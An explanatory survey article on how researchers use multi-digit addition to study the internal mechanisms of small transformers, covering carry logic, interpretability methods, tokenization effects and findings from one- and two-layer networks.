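# Multi-digit addition as a testbed for mechanistic interpretability

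## Why do researchers study how a language model adds two numbers?

Multi-digit addition is a common test problem in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what procedure a trained neural network follows. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training process, but they don't write the procedure. It results from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs are good. Even if the finished network adds correctly, researchers still have to work out how.

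For most of what a language model does, researchers have little to compare a proposed explanation with. They have more for addition, because people understand addition completely. But a researcher who knows an algorithm for addition still has to find out which algorithm a particular network uses, and it can be surprisingly different.

### From "36+59=" to "95"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of text pieces, or tokens, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Suppose that each character is one token, as in the small networks that researchers train on arithmetic. Then "36+59=" has six tokens: 3, 6, +, 5, 9 and =. (Many general-purpose models have a single token for 36. That changes the details but not the outline.)

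The embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model also encodes each token's position, since 36 and 63 contain the same digits in a different order. Each position then has one running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the output of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so it can hold many separate pieces of information at once.

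Each layer of the network has two parts: attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads copy information between positions. Each head computes how heavily each position should draw on each earlier one (its attention pattern), then adds in a transformed copy of the information at the heavily weighted positions. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) points out that heads are the only components that can move information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately, using simple units called neurons to combine the information already there in nonlinear ways.

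The model predicts the first digit of the sum at the last position, the one with "=". At the start, the vector there contains no information about 3, 6, 5 or 9, so attention heads have to bring that information in, and MLP layers have to combine it. The output step, or unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token, and if the model adds correctly, the token 9 gets the highest score. The 9 is then added to the end of the sequence, and the network runs again on seven tokens. This time the last position should yield 5.

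To add 36 and 59 on paper, one starts with 6 + 9 = 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1. A transformer that writes from left to right has to output the 9 in 95 before the 5. Since 3 + 5 is only 8, the network has to compute whether the units column carries before it outputs the first digit. Much of the research on addition looks for this carry information inside the network.

### What interpretability researchers hope to recover

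Elhage and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where a programmer tries to recover source code from an unreadable binary. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. One use they hope for is monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning. To gain this understanding, a researcher breaks the network into parts, describes what each part does, and tests whether those descriptions are correct.

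This research usually produces a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, treats a circuit as a graph whose nodes are typically attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the flows of information between them. Work on addition often defines a node more narrowly, as one component at one token position, because the same head can do one job at "=" and another at the next digit. Researchers commonly test a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and measuring how closely the remainder reproduces the full network's behaviour.

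A circuit can pass that check and still mislead. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is also the sum of two binary digits without the carry. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each of those circuits had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

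They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for values that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicts. They found a perfect match for both algorithms.

It's hard to tell how worrying this is for larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues made their networks wider, the number of valid explanations rose sharply. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates, so a network trained on more tasks may have fewer valid explanations. They also grant that someone who only wants to predict or steer a network may not need a unique explanation. But a researcher can't assume that an explanation is the only valid one just because it passes a strict causal test.

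In pretrained language models, researchers can also mistake a near-constant signal for stored knowledge. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, identified 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that mattered for two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the correct answer by 27 per cent, and the effect carried over to new questions. Zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the original 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the answers barely changed, because those values are nearly the same whatever the question is. The model relies on this signal, but there was no sign that it contains information about any particular capital. The experiment covered only ten questions, with ten more held out to repeat it, but that is enough to show that an ordinary control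 with random neurons can fail to reveal this mistake.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers use "ground truth" for whatever they check an explanation against. With addition, the phrase can mean three quite different things.

Ground truth for addition can mean the correct output, which for 36+59 is 95. It can also mean a known correct algorithm, such as the schoolbook method of adding column by column from the right, or the mechanism the network actually uses, including which components compute which quantities and where those quantities go next.

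Researchers can compute the correct sum of any two numbers and prove that an addition algorithm is correct, but they still have to find out which mechanism a trained network uses. Ordinary training pushes a network toward correct outputs, which many mechanisms could produce. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. One has few attention connections because its training penalised them. In its first layer, each answer digit draws on the two digits it needs, and in its second layer, it draws on the carry only when there is one. The other network spreads its attention widely over the input. These different attention patterns don't prove that the networks do different arithmetic, since the same quantities might travel by different routes.

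A network's method can be very different from the one people expect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than the simple carries people might expect, and researchers understood it only after examining the network's internal workings.

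Researchers could easily grade an interpretability method if they knew the network's true mechanism. Mueller and colleagues note that they could then compute precision (how many of the connections a method reports belong in the circuit) and recall (how many of the circuit's connections the method found). The mechanism of an ordinary trained network is not known in advance, so some researchers also work with networks whose mechanism they have built in.

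### What makes addition useful anyway

Training data is free because a program can pick random numbers and add them, producing as many solved problems as researchers want. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) generated new problems at every training step in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*.

There are also far too many problems to memorise. Two five-digit numbers can form 10 billion pairs (100,000 × 100,000). Quirke and Barez trained their network on 1.8 million of these, under 0.02 per cent, and Quirke and colleagues' later networks have only about 10 million parameters. If such a network gets nearly all of a large random sample right, it must be computing the answers in some way.

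This argument rules out a lookup table of whole problems, but a network can still easily store the sums for single columns, because there are only 100 possible pairs of digits. The argument also fails for short sums, so longer numbers make much better evidence. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and a large language model could in principle have memorised 36+59=95.

Addition problems also divide into natural groups. *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023) suggests several. Every column carries in 33333+88888, only the hundreds column carries in 22222+44944, and no column carries in 12345+87654, where every pair of digits sums to exactly 9. A component that supposedly detects carries should behave differently on 33333+88888 and 12345+87654, and a researcher can make that prediction before running the network.

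Researchers can also name the hard cases in advance. Most are carry cascades, in which a carry passes through columns whose digits sum to 9, as in 555+448. A network's wrong answer often shows what failed. For example, a network that answers 85 for 36+59 has lost the carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of multiplication, similarly recommends multi-digit arithmetic as a testbed because every problem has a verifiable answer and the failures are diagnostic.

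### The standard methods, applied to a sum

Researchers have two broad ways of examining a network. They can change something inside it and watch the output, or they can leave it unchanged and study its activations, which are the values its components produce for a given input.

The simplest change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see how the model's errors change. Quirke and Barez used averages to ablate each of the three attention heads in a one-layer addition network. On problems that need no carry, ablating one head raised the loss (the measure of error used in training) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They concluded that the head with the large effect adds the two digits in a column.

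Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. For example, the numbers being added in 36+59=95 and 36+51=87 have the same tens digits, but only the first sum has a carry. If a component at "=" conveys only the carry, then copying its activation from the 36+51 run into the 36+59 run should change the answer's first digit from 9 to 8. An advantage of this method, which Mueller and colleagues stress, is that it only gives the component values it would really have on some input. Setting a neuron to zero doesn't guarantee this, as the capital-city neurons showed.

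Path patching does the same thing to a single connection. Suppose one head brings information about 6 and 9 to the "=" position, where several later components use it. The researcher changes only what one of those components, such as a particular MLP layer, receives from the head. If the 9 still becomes an 8, the carry travels along that connection.

The most common method that doesn't alter the network is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from the activations. A researcher might train a probe on the vector at "=" to predict whether the units column carries. High accuracy shows that the vector contains this information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Because the digits determine the carry, a flexible enough probe could also extract 6 and 9 from the vector and compute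 the carry itself.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that one can plot them. Quirke and colleagues plotted the outputs of individual attention heads with one dot per problem, coloured by whether the two digits in a column sum to at most 8, to exactly 9, or to 10 or more. The three colours formed distinct clusters. This is suggestive, but a plot can't show what later layers do with the difference. Quirke and colleagues rated their confidence in the PCA evidence as "medium", lower than for ablation and activation patching.

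A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will have one clear meaning. For addition, an ideal feature would be active exactly when the units column produces a carry. The method is appealing because nobody has to specify the carry beforehand, but it may not find such a feature. Mueller and colleagues compared ways of locating known quantities across the tasks in their benchmark and found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

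### From training curves to a testbed

Interest in ordinary multi-digit addition grew out of a puzzle about training. Quirke and Barez credit Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum with observing in 2022 that when a network learns five-digit addition, the error on each digit of the answer drops at a different time, so each digit has its own training curve. The order of the drops varies from run to run. Nanda and Lieberum did not identify the circuits that produce these curves.

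To explain the curves, Philip Quirke hypothesized at a hackathon in 2023 that the network builds addition from five small tasks. Three concern a single column: adding the two digits without any carry, detecting whether they force a carry, and detecting whether they sum to 9. The other two use those results to add an incoming carry to a column and to pass a carry through a column that sums to 9. If the network learns these tasks at different times for different digits, the error should fall in separate steps, roughly as it does in the curves. Quirke also proposed experiments, such as zeroing the suspected carry neurons and checking that the carry disappears, but had not yet run any.

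So the hypothesis fitted curves that its author had already seen. Quirke went further and claimed, openly without proof, that any other set of tasks would be "fundamentally equivalent" to this one. That is a step from what addition requires to what one network does, and it is where a plausible account can go wrong. The hypothesis implied, for instance, that the units digit would usually come first in training, because it never needs a carry. In the network that Quirke and Barez studied later that year, the fastest digit was the leading one, which is always 0 or 1. (The units digit did end up with the lowest error.)

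By 2026 the framing had become more cautious. In their paper's revision that year, Quirke and colleagues call addition and subtraction a "controlled, exactly-solvable testbed" and acknowledge that a trained network may use a valid algorithm that no person would write by hand. They describe their account of the mechanism as "a hypothesis to be attacked, not defended", and report discarding earlier candidates that failed their controls.

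## What must any correct method of addition work out?

The schoolbook method works column by column from the right and needs only two digits and a carry at each step, however long the numbers are. The carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible total in a column is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19.

This right-to-left order doesn't suit a language model that writes the leading digit first, and in longer numbers the carry it needs may start many columns away. Compare 555 + 444 = 999 with 555 + 445 = 1000. The problems differ by one in the units column, but their answers, written with four digits as 0999 and 1000, differ in every place. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma that a method that writes the answer from left to right needs access to every digit of both numbers from the first digit it writes.

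### Three quantities for each column

Column 0 is the units column, column numbers increase to the left, and aₙ and bₙ are the two digits in column n. Quirke and colleagues break addition into three quantities per column, abbreviated SA, ST and SV.

The digit sum, SA, ignores any incoming carry:

- SAₙ = (aₙ + bₙ) mod 10

Here "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit, so 5 + 8 gives 3.

The carry status, ST, is what one can tell about a column's outgoing carry from its own two digits:

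- STₙ = no, if aₙ + bₙ is at most 8
- STₙ = yes, if aₙ + bₙ is at least 10
- STₙ = uncertain, if aₙ + bₙ is exactly 9

If the digits in a column sum to 8 or less, the column can't produce a carry, even if a 1 comes in. If they sum to 10 or more, it always produces one. If they sum to 9, it produces a carry only if one comes in. No carry ever comes into the units column, so a sum of 9 there never produces one.

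The resolved carry, SV, is the carry that really leaves the column. To find it, one combines the statuses of neighbouring columns by a simple rule: keep the higher column's status unless it is uncertain, and in that case take the lower column's. In symbols:

- SV₀ = ST₀
- SVₙ = STₙ, if STₙ is yes or no
- SVₙ = SVₙ₋₁, if STₙ is uncertain

The answer digit in column n is then (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10, where SVₙ₋₁ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The units digit is SA₀, and the carry out of the top column becomes the leading digit.

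The carry into a column depends on the nearest lower column whose digits don't sum to 9. The carry is 1 if those digits sum to 10 or more, and 0 if they sum to 8 or less. Any columns in between sum to 9, so each carries only if it receives a carry. Columns further down have no effect. If all the lower columns sum to 9, there is no carry.

Here is the whole calculation for 555 + 448:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
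|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| Digit sum | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Carry status | uncertain | uncertain | yes |
| Resolved carry (going out) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The carry out of the hundreds column supplies the leading 1, so the answer is 1003. One can also combine the statuses from left to right, the order in which a model reads the digits. The combined status of the hundreds and tens columns is still "uncertain", and including the units column changes it to "yes".

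### Adding long numbers in a few steps

With the schoolbook method, a column can't be completed until the carry from the column to its right is known. Engineers have long used the carry-lookahead adder to avoid this delay in computer hardware. *A Logarithmic-Depth Quantum Carry-Lookahead Adder* (Draper, Kutin and colleagues, 2008) explains the classical version before adapting it to quantum computers. In binary, two 0s "kill" a carry, two 1s "generate" one, and a 0 and a 1 "propagate" any incoming carry. These are the binary counterparts of "no", "yes" and "uncertain", and they combine by the same rule.

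The rule is associative, so grouping the columns differently does not change the result. An adder can therefore merge neighbouring columns into pairs, pairs into fours and fours into eights, doing all the merges in each round in parallel. Sixteen columns take four rounds.

The number of steps needn't grow at all if each component can take many inputs at once. A carry comes into a column exactly when some lower column has the status "yes" and every column in between sums to 9. A circuit can test all possible starting columns at the same time and then check whether any passed, so longer numbers need more gates but no more layers. *Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits* (2015) gives a three-layer circuit that detects a carry into the top position.

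Addition then takes a fixed sequence of steps, each done for all digits in parallel: find the digit sums and statuses, find the carries, and add the carries to the digit sums. This matters for transformers because they have a fixed number of layers, and an attention head can draw on many positions at once. Training won't necessarily produce such a method.

A correct method does not have to use carry statuses either. The carry into the hundreds column is 1 exactly when the two-digit numbers at the end of each addend sum to at least 100. In 555 + 448, for example, 55 + 48 = 103, so the carry is 1. A network could compare this sum with 100 without ever computing whether a column sums to 9. Quirke and Barez therefore overstate their case when they present a similar list of tasks as necessary for "any" algorithm.

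### Why random problems hide mistakes

Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, one sums to 0, two sum to 1, and so on up to nine that sum to 8, so 45 pairs have the status "no". Ten pairs sum to 9, and the remaining 45 sum to 10 or more.

With random digits, a carry has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a column that sums to 9, so each further column makes a cascade ten times rarer. A carry that starts in the units column and passes through all the others, as in 555 + 448, occurs in 0.45 per cent of random three-digit problems, 45 in a million five-digit problems, and 4.5 in 10 billion ten-digit problems. A test of a million random ten-digit problems would almost certainly not include one.

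Quirke and colleagues put the frequency of their deepest class of cascades at about 3 in 10,000 for ten-digit questions. This is close to the 2.7 in 10,000 chance that a carry passes through at least four columns whose digits sum to 9 somewhere in the number, so the class must include cascades shorter than full length.

A method can be wrong in principle and still score very well. For example, a method that follows a carry through one column that sums to 9, but no further, would still get 98.65 per cent of random five-digit problems right. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network had this kind of weakness and was about 99 per cent accurate.

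The remedy is to put more hard cases into the training data. Quirke and colleagues changed randomly chosen digits in one of a problem's two numbers so that those columns summed to 9. They enriched 60 per cent of their training data with this and other rare cases, some of them for subtraction, and left the rest random. But in their early, smaller networks, more cascades in the data made training faster without reducing the final loss. The smallest network with a much lower loss had two layers, each with three attention heads.

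Lee and colleagues balanced their training data by the number of carries. Their 10,000 three-digit examples included roughly 2,500 each with zero, one, two and three carries, and they also gave extra weight to shorter numbers. Accuracy improved across the board compared with random sampling. But counting carries is a poor way to find cascades. The sum 555 + 555 has three carries, but each column produces its own carry. About two-thirds of random three-digit problems with three carries likewise have no column that sums to 9.

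Tests are more informative when they sort problems by where the carries come from. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) divides three-digit sums below 1000 into five groups: no carry, a carry only from the tens, a carry only from the units, carries that the units and tens each produce on their own, and a carry from the units that passes through a tens column summing to 9. The last group makes up about 4 per cent of the 500,500 possible problems, so a network could fail on all of it and still score about 96 per cent overall. Scoring each group separately would reveal that failure.

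### How the format of the numbers changes the task

Some researchers train networks to write the answer backwards, so that 1003 becomes 3001. Lee and colleagues show in their second lemma that a method which starts with the units needs only the two digits in the column and the carry from the previous column to work out each digit of the answer. The digits already written also help to recover that carry. If a column sums to 9 and the answer has a 0 there, a carry must have come in and another must go out to the next column. A network can follow a cascade of carries of any length in this way, one column at a time.

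In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a network with about 10.6 million parameters learned three-digit addition far more easily when it wrote the answer's digits in reverse. With the usual order, its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85 per cent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it went from failure to perfect addition somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

Digits already written also help when a model writes the answer from left to right, the usual order. The 1 in 1003 shows that the hundreds column produced a carry. The digits in that column sum to only 9, so it must also have received a carry, and the next digit is 0. Most of the difficulty of a cascade therefore falls on the first digit it affects. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives a cruder example. If the sum of two random single digits has a 1 in the tens place, its units digit is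 likely to be small. A network might learn such a shortcut instead of learning to add.

Reversing the answer doesn't always make training easier. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about the same size on a million addition problems, each with four numbers of up to three digits. The network learned faster with the usual order, and in both orders it learned the higher digits of the answer first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training picks up the easiest correlations first. Large leading digits in the question tend to go with a large leading digit in the answer, whereas the lower digits don't correlate with any single input digit until one takes the carry into account. When they replaced the thousands digit of the training answers with a random one, the network also failed to learn the lower digits.

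These results don't contradict the lemmas, which concern the information each digit requires. The lemmas don't address what a network learns easily, which may well depend on how many numbers it has to add and how much training data it gets.

The choice of tokens also changes the task. PaLM, Qwen and early Llama models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. With three-digit tokens, addition is effectively in base 1000. Each "column" is a pair of numbers between 0 and 999, and if they sum to exactly 999, whether the column produces a carry depends on whether it receives one. Only one pair in a thousand does this, but there are a million possible pairs instead of 100, and the model has to compute all the carries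 inside a token before it writes that token.

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that the tokens of the answer matter more than those of the question. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition, using every combination of single-digit and whole-number tokens for the question and answer, and wrote all numbers units first. Networks with the same answer format had similar training curves, regardless of the question format. Accuracy followed the answer format less closely. Among the best saved versions of each network, both mixed formats reached about 99 per cent, and only the format with whole-number tokens in both question and answer did clearly worse, at 85 per cent.

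Their probe results give better support. At the "=" sign, a linear probe could read the units digit from networks that wrote one digit at a time, but did little better than chance on the other digits. It could also read the tens and hundreds from networks that had to write the whole answer at once. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the leading digit first, the probe's accuracy on the second digit rose from 11 to 29 per cent in networks with single-digit tokens throughout. This fits the arithmetic, since the first digit now depends on a carry from the next column.

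Such differences make it risky to compare models without checking how they tokenize numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models with different number formats without mentioning the difference.

Multi-digit tokens can also misalign the columns. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left (*IGC*, 2025), so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. The place value of a digit within its token then depends on the length of the number. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped digits in the same way, and *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested the effect by inserting commas to force grouping from the right (8,302,080). On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent for GPT-4 (March 2023 versions of both). Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as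 commas, but extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged didn't help.

When numbers were written without commas and the answer was longer than both of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 per cent of problems right. It almost always went wrong at the fourth digit, which is the first digit of the second token. Singh and Strouse suspect that the misaligned tokens were the cause. The carry that makes the answer longer seems a less likely explanation, since the number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy on the other problems.

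With single-digit tokens, researchers can align the columns by padding every number with leading zeros to a fixed length, so that the hundreds digit, for example, is always in the same position. Lee and colleagues saw better results with padding, though they later found that a "$" sign at the start and end of each example worked as well. Padding also fixes the place value of the answer's first digit. Without it, 998 starts with a hundreds digit and 1003 with a thousands digit, so the model has to work out the length of the answer before writing the first digit. If answers are padded to four digits, as in 0998 and 1003, the first digit is the resolved carry out of the hundreds column.

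## What do one- and two-layer transformers learn when trained to add?

Two early studies examined how small addition networks work. In 2023, Quirke and Barez analysed a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers. A year later, Kruthoff analysed two-layer networks that mostly add three-digit numbers. The one-layer network couldn't follow long carry cascades. Later networks can, so this isn't a limit of transformers in general. The failure is still interesting because Quirke and Barez could tell from the network's internals which problems it would get wrong.

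### Three columns at a time

Quirke and Barez's network has a single layer with three attention heads and an MLP. Each digit is one token, and the answer always has six digits, so a sum below 100,000 starts with a 0. The training data included extra problems with cascades.

To find out where the calculation happens, Quirke and Barez ablated the network's activations at one token position at a time. No position before the "=" sign mattered. The network does the whole calculation in six steps, starting at "=", and at each step it computes the digit it is about to write. When they disabled the heads at one of these positions, usually only that digit went wrong. The network doesn't work out any carries while it is still reading the second number, although it could work out some of them then.

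At each step, a head attends to one column (a digit from each number), then moves one column to the right at the next step. On a plot of attention with one row per step, each number produces a descending diagonal, so Quirke and Barez call the pattern a "double staircase". The three heads are one column apart, so together they attend to three neighbouring columns at each step.

Take the thousands digit of 13465 + 24582 = 038047. On Quirke and Barez's account, the heads supply the following:

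- The thousands digits, 3 and 4, give a digit sum of 7.
- The hundreds digits, 4 and 5, sum to 9, so their carry status is uncertain.
- The tens digits, 6 and 8, produce a carry.

The MLP combines these results. The carry from the tens passes through the hundreds, so the answer digit is 8. There are ten possible digit sums, three statuses for the next column and two possibilities (carry or no carry) for the column after that, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP is a lookup table that stores the right digit for each combination. In half of the cases, that digit is the digit sum, and in the other half it is the next digit up (or 0 after 9).

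They argue that the MLP is large enough to hold such a table, but didn't test whether it does. The MLP could instead find the carry by comparing a two-digit sum (here, 46 + 58 = 104) with 100, as described earlier.

The evidence about the heads is better, at least for the one that supplies the digit sum. It is the only one of the three heads for which ablation badly damages carry-free sums. For a middle digit such as the thousands, ablating it also does the most damage overall. Ablating the head for the next column to the right does less, and ablating the head for the column after that does little. This order fits the account, but it would fit many others too, because in any correct method a column two places to the right seldom affects the answer digit.

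Quirke and Barez chose three heads because that gave the clearest attention patterns. With two heads, a single head attends to several columns at once. With four, two of the heads have the same pattern and seem to share a task. A second three-head network, with a different random seed and training method, behaved much like the first and had the same weakness. Networks for 10- and 15-digit numbers also showed the staircase. Quirke and Barez conclude that transformers trained on addition converge on a consistent algorithm, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from one-layer networks alone.

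### The carries it couldn't follow

A network that uses three columns at a time can follow a carry through one column that sums to 9, but not through two. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry starts in the units and passes through both the tens and the hundreds. When the network computes the thousands digit, its heads attend only as far as the tens, where 4 + 5 produces a carry only if the units do. Quirke and Barez predicted that the network would fail on sums like this, and experiments confirmed that the loss was low on problems like 45 + 55 and high on problems like 445 + 555.

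In 2026, Quirke and colleagues retrained the one-layer design and counted 12,621 errors in a million test problems. The method described earlier, which follows a carry through one 9 but no further, would make about 13,500 errors in a million random problems, which is close if the test problems were random. The network may do slightly better because of the answer's first two digits. Quirke and Barez noticed that it uses its heads differently for those digits and learns them faster, but they didn't work out how. A two-layer network with the same random seed made no errors in a million problems.

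The successful prediction is evidence that each answer digit depends on only three columns, but not that the model combines them using a lookup table, since any other way of combining them would fail on the same problems.

We could learn more from the network's wrong answers. For 555 + 446 = 1001, Quirke and Barez's account gives 0001. The thousands digit misses the carry, but the hundreds digit is right because its calculation can take the units column into account. Yet Quirke and colleagues give the network's answer as 0901. A cruder method, which checks only whether the column to the right produces a carry by itself, would produce that answer. But it would also fail on 45 + 55, which the original network could do, and it would get about 17 per cent of random five-digit problems wrong instead of just over 1 per cent. So 0901 may be a simplified illustration rather than an answer the network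 really gave.

Quirke and colleagues tried several ways to repair the one-layer network. Using four or five heads didn't help, and neither did replacing "=" with the word "equals", spelled out letter by letter, which gave the network extra steps between the question and the answer. The extra steps couldn't help because the heads in a one-layer network can only read the original tokens, not anything the network computed at an earlier position. The network therefore can't build up a carry over several steps.

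Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained one-layer networks on five-digit addition and tested them on 10,000 new random problems. Accuracy was 89.1 per cent with one head, 98.7 with two, 99.9 with three and 100 with four or more. They also saw a staircase, and they attribute the network's unsteady performance on cascades to its heads concentrating on three adjacent columns.

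But a network that used only three columns could get at most about 98.65 per cent of random problems right. If Qiu and colleagues' figures count whole answers, their better networks must use more information than the attention patterns suggest. They report ablations only for multiplication, so it's hard to say where the extra information comes from.

### What the training curves show

Quirke and Barez split each answer digit's training curve by the kind of carrying the problems involve. For the middle digits, the loss on carry-free problems starts as high as the loss on problems with an ordinary carry. Both then fall quickly, with the carry-free problems ahead, before declining slowly. One would expect this if the network has to add digits correctly before it can adjust them for a carry. The curve stays noisy for problems where a carry has to pass through a 9. Qiu and colleagues saw the same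 differences between types of problem.

Quirke and Barez's network learned the leading digit first, but Qiu and colleagues' learned the units digit first. Both digits are easy to work out, since the units digit never needs a carry and the top column alone determines the leading digit in nine problems out of ten. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a transformer that output its answers in reverse also learned the leading digit first, before its overall accuracy jumped, even though it output that digit last.

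Quirke and Barez take the separate curves as a sign that the network learns each digit "semi-independently", in parallel streams. But digits can have separate curves and still depend on each other during training. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add four numbers and found that they couldn't learn the lower digits when the thousands digit in the training answers was random. They then kept the answers correct but stopped training the network on the thousands digit. The error on the other three digits stayed near 90 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

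Zhao and colleagues' six-layer networks wrote their answers backwards, so they wrote the lower digits before the thousands digit and couldn't use it as input. Even so, learning to compute the thousands digit seems to have given the networks something they needed for the lower digits. The same may not hold for Quirke and Barez's network, because Zhao and colleagues used six layers and a harder task, but separate learning curves don't establish that a network has separate circuits.

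### Two layers with separate jobs

Kruthoff's main networks are encoders, so every position can attend to every other, including later ones. They produce the whole answer at once, predicting one digit at each of the three "=" signs that follow the question. The networks are tiny, with two heads per layer and 128 neurons in each MLP, and all the sums are below 1000. Kruthoff trained six, with different starting weights, on 30 per cent of the possible problems, and all six reached perfect accuracy.

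Kruthoff divides addition into four steps and finds a place for each one in the network:

1. The first layer adds the two digits in each column.
2. The first layer also separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones.
3. The attention heads in the second layer determine which columns receive a carry.
4. The MLP in the second layer adds the carry.

The first layer's heads again form staircases. They copy information about each digit to the matching digit in the other number, where the residual stream adds it to the information already there. When Kruthoff removed the connection that preserves this existing information, accuracy fell to 13 per cent. The combined vector doesn't yet represent the sum of the two digits, because 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 give different vectors. After the first layer's MLP, however, a PCA plot shows distinct groups for sums below 10 and sums of at least 10, with sums of exactly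 9 set apart.

One of the two heads in the second layer always mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff calls it the "decision head". Without it, the networks still got every digit right where a carry was due. Where the tens or hundreds digit didn't need a carry, they were right only 31 to 58 per cent of the time on average, and the wrong digits were one too high. So the head seems to supply the information the network needs to avoid adding a carry where none is due. The results varied widely between the six networks.

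Ablating the final MLP had almost the opposite effect. The units digit, which never receives a carry, was still right at least 96 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the other two digits were right, averaged over the six networks.

| Type of problem | Example | Hundreds digit right | Tens digit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 456 | 90% | 95% |
| Carry from the tens only | 152 + 163 | 14% | 99% |
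| Carry from the units only | 126 + 137 | 89% | 10% |
| Separate carries from both | 156 + 167 | 14% | 1% |
| Carry from the units through a 9 | 156 + 247 | 12% | 0% |

In the damaged network, digits that needed a carry were right at most 14 per cent of the time, and adding 1 to the wrong ones made them correct. The network still added the digits but left out the carry, as one would expect if the final MLP adds it.

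Kruthoff then looked for the neurons responsible for carrying by selecting those more active on carry problems than on carry-free ones. In one network, ablating about 86 such neurons completely removed the ability to carry but left all the other digits correct. These neurons made up two-thirds of the MLP, so carrying isn't confined to a few specialised neurons. In a version with 1,024 neurons, the group contained about 650. Removing that whole MLP usually damaged carry-free sums as well, so a larger MLP apparently has other functions besides carrying.

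The four steps recurred in most of Kruthoff's other networks, but not always in the same places. With three layers, no single decision head appeared, and the work seemed to be spread over the heads of the last two layers. One network trained on less data moved the carry information in its first layer instead of its second.

The division of labour also changed when Kruthoff trained a network to handle longer numbers. Networks trained only on three-digit sums got 10 to 15 per cent of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit examples to the roughly 150,000 three-digit ones raised this to 93 per cent. This network still had staircases, and its second layer still separated columns that receive a carry from those that don't. But its final MLP was no longer clearly responsible for adding the carry. Ablating it also reduced accuracy on sums without carries, and the network could still carry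 into the three highest digits.

### Hints of the same steps in larger models

Kruthoff also looked for these steps in Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr, three language models from 2023 with seven billion parameters each. On 1,000 sums of four-digit numbers, Alpaca was right 33 per cent of the time, Llemma 87 per cent and Zephyr 85 per cent. Most of Llemma's and Zephyr's mistakes were in carrying.

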